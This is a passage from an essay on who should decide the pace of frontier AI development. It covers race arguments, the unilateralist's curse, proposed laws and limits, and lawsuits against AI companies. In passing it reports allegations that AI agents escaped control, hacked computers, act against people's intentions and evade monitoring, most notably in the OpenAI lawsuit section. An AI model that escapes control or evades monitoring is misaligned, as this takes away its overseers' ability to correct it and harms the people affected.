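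Lovely goes too far in assuming that no public would vote to build it. Polls show that Americans want AI development to slow down, but they don't show that most would give up its benefits for good. Democracies also rarely vote on whether to invent something. Governments regulated electricity and the internet after they were invented, without holding a referendum on either. That is a poor precedent for a technology that could kill everyone, because governments might not get the chance to regulate it afterwards.

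In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, argues that Amodei is sincere but that his worry comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, because they would make its rivals adopt practices it already has.

Self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and on November 30 Anthropic announced steps that could reduce its lead, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. But Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so investors apparently didn't see the steps as much of a sacrifice. Karpf's point is stronger as an argument about conflicts of interest, which applies whatever anyone's motives are. Even an honest judge can't hear a case involving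 a company whose shares she owns, because the public can't check what influenced her.

### "Others would build it anyway"

This argument matters most because, if it is sound, a developer can accept every other objection and keep building. A public dispute over it began in autumn 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander criticised campaigners who want AI companies to warn the world and stop immediately, whatever their rivals do.

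Alexander's first choice, according to a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants those companies to build the dangerous systems first, with as large a lead as possible, and use the lead to make them safe. In *Three Points on AI Safety*, a newsletter post sponsored by an AI company, Decker (2026) argues that a lead might help because precautions such as closer monitoring are expensive, and a company can take them only if no competitor is about to overtake it. Decker also argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

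The claim that stopping would change little is largely right for one company acting alone. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is usually six to twelve months at most. If one of them stopped for good, the world would probably get much the same AI a few months later. But if all the American developers stopped, the delay could be six to twelve months, a good part of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would make a big difference. So the argument is much weaker for the American companies as a group than for any one of them, and each cites the others as its reason to continue.

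It also depends on rivals being less careful, which can't be true for every developer. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's last resort is effectively the same plan held by people who openly want America to dominate AI, since both groups think that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good side, and that they should therefore hurry. The industry's history supports him. According to Häggström, distrust of DeepMind helped inspire OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and later xAI. Each new company that set out to be the responsible one became another rival that the others could cite as a reason to hurry.

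People could find out whether rivals would follow a company that stopped. After Amodei called for slower progress in September, Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. This is weak evidence, because agreeing on social media doesn't commit a company to stopping. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company test its rivals by stopping its research on making models more capable, moving the staff to safety and products, and starting again if nobody else stops. At worst, the company would lose some of its lead. Irving thinks this is more realistic than having companies promise to stop if others do, because companies that made that promise would have to act on ambiguous signs of what their rivals were doing.

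Even if a careful company does little extra harm by continuing, that doesn't give it the right to decide how much harm other people should risk. If two factories poison a river and either would poison it alone, each can correctly claim that closing by itself would change nothing, but the people downstream can still demand that both stop. Häggström similarly writes that an explanation of the AI companies' behaviour is not automatically an excuse for it.

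Anyone who uses this argument sincerely is also committed to supporting a rule that would stop everyone, because the argument relies entirely on there being no such rule. Amodei asks for rules, but he rejects a complete halt even if others would join it. A developer that lobbied against regulation could not defend itself with this argument.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous project can go ahead even when every developer is honest and most think it is a bad idea, because it takes only one developer to proceed. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

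Take a project whose true value is −1, so that it does more harm than good. Several judges estimate its value separately, and each goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Their errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so a judge goes ahead only after overestimating the value by more than one standard deviation. A single judge does this about 16 per cent of the time. If five judges make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

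1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58.

This can happen even if nobody is reckless, because the most optimistic judge makes the decision. The more judges there are, the further that judge's estimate is likely to be from the truth.

AI developers fit the model only loosely. They read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and any one of them is less likely to be far more optimistic than the rest. But they all stand to profit from going ahead, which probably makes them all more optimistic. The table shows how much each of these two effects matters for five judges.

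| Errors of the five judges | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Independent | 58% |
| Half of the variance shared | 41% |
| Identical | 16% |
| Independent, but each judge overestimates by an extra 0.5 on average | 84% |

The judges in the model also can't see what the others do, whereas a real company that sees four competent rivals holding back has a reason to doubt its own optimism. But in a race, seeing what rivals do can have the opposite effect, because once one company starts, the others have more reason to start too.

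The usual remedy is for the judges to decide together. If going ahead required three votes out of five, independent judges would approve the harmful project only about 3 per cent of the time. Without a vote, each judge could require a higher estimate before going ahead. If five judges each used a threshold of about 0.8 instead of zero, the harmful project would be no more likely to go ahead than if a single judge decided with a threshold of zero. But a vote would not correct errors that all the judges share, so a committee of AI companies would still be biased by profit.

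The curse can also stop a project that is worth doing. If the project's true value is +1 and any of the five can block it, the chance that at least one does is also 58 per cent. The model is therefore as much an argument against giving every country or company a veto as against letting any of them go ahead alone.

### Proposals to move the decision

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the United States and its allies would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Karpf doubts this step will work without legal backing. He points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government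 requires them to be there. If evaluators earn much less than the company's employees, they may apply for jobs at the company they are checking.

In his second essay, Amodei partly answers this objection. He wants a federal law that would require risk assessments and testing, with a power to block both the release of a model and its training. Developers could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models during a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused by carelessness.

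Until the law Dario Amodei has proposed exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days for each new generation of models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations, these waits will have delayed it by only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the waiting period in the proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days, so most of the benefit depends on the law. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

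Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It presents limits on AI as a way to preserve human control. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, but how strict the limits are would depend on who revises them.

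OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing such limits partly on a model's perplexity after the first stage of training, which measures how well it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but found three faults in it.

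The first problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn through rewards to solve problems and write code. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also make its model's perplexity look worse without making the model less able. And if the limit covered only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

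Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity have improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best ones. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Kaplan also wants to track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would be an improvement, but somebody would still have to decide how much ability is too much.

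Hélène Landemore, who defends the wisdom of diverse groups, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want ordinary people to decide. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each could leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller meal but a certain one. Nobody prefers the hare, so the hunters need a reason to trust each other more than they need a ruler. With invented values, let a shared slowdown be worth 3 to each company, racing ahead 1, and slowing down alone 0. If there are two companies, each should slow down if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so. If there are five, the condition is

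3 × p⁴ > 1,

so each must think every other company is more than 76 per cent likely to slow down, assuming that they decide independently.

Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who work for the companies, and judge them by the companies' own thresholds, can't create trust between rivals, let alone between governments. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Of 1,000 members chosen in proportion to population, about 40 would be American. No other proposal comes closer to consulting everyone at risk. But an assembly independent of every government would have no police or courts to enforce its decisions. Some players may also prefer not to slow down even if their rivals would. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, and someone who believes that has little reason to slow down.

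Governments have made less specific proposals. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord isn't an act of Congress, and *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported in November that President Trump had so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Countries have yet to negotiate it.

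| Proposal | Who sets the level | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary steps | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress and an agency | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The government |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Developers, by agreement | Possibly the evaluators OpenAI has promised to admit | Each developer |
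| Landemore and Tang's assembly | Citizens from around the world | Independent evaluators | Governments and companies willing to comply |
| Manchester Compact | Governments, by agreement | Independent checkers | Probably each government |

Amodei's proposed law is the only one of these proposals that would clearly let a public body stop a company against its will. But he gives no maximum probability of catastrophe, and words like "unacceptable" would leave the agency to decide how much risk to allow. Congress could do better by voting on a maximum itself, or at least by requiring the agency to publish one.

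Companies have also consulted the public, but they have kept control over how the answers are used. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, and later used one of the principles, on respecting disability rights, in the version of Claude that it sold. Lovely calls this sort of exercise little more than "market research", since companies ask people how they would adjust AI and not whether to build it. That undersells an honest experiment, but Anthropic had no obligation to use any of the answers, whereas the Cambridge board's recommendations on recombinant DNA became law.

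### Taking developers to court

Some opponents have asked judges to intervene. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI at or beyond human level, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are a public nuisance because they unreasonably interfere with the public's health, safety or property.

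The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks an order to stop the defendant companies from developing or deploying new models. Much of its evidence comes from the defendants themselves. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly, and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. By November 13 no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

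These nonprofits may get a hearing more easily than the people who sued over the Large Hadron Collider. They say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association that had diverted staff to oppose an insurer's policy. So the nonprofits may not need to show that AI will probably kill any of their members.

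California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. He relies on the same law and on public nuisance law, but makes narrower claims. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, that the attack was foreseeable, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also seeking civil penalties. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The case is at an early stage.

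A lawsuit can affect a developer's decisions before a judge rules. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not decided by mid-November, but OpenAI said that after Florida's filing it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In another case, plaintiffs object to slowing AI down, and accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to do so.

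California law partly determines whether a court can set a level of risk that no legislature has set. In 1999 the state's Supreme Court held that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has clearly permitted, but may find a practice unfair even if no other law forbids it. Developers will probably argue that California permitted their work when it passed SB 53, its law on safety frameworks. The plaintiffs can answer that requiring developers to publish precautions does not permit them to endanger people, which seems the better reading.

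Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for having promoted lead paint for home interiors decades earlier, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought the legislature should set such policy. Both cases concerned harm that had already happened, which is much easier to prove than a disputed chance of extinction.

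Judges can also sensibly make some orders more easily than others. A judge can hold OpenAI to its own promises, or require better isolation and monitoring after a known failure, without anyone having to decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Judges routinely make similar decisions about factories and hospitals. But to freeze all new models, a judge would have to conclude that the remaining risk was too high whatever the benefits, and later decide when it had become low enough to lift the order.

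That would give the decision to one trial judge, who answers to the voters of San Francisco, about one ten-thousandth of humanity. The companies' executives answer to even fewer people, and California or Congress could replace the judge's order with a law. A temporary freeze until a legislature set a limit would therefore be easier to defend than a permanent one. In Neubauer, Germany's constitutional court gave parliament a deadline, but an American court can't do the same to Congress. If Congress did nothing, the judge would have to keep deciding how much risk the world should run.
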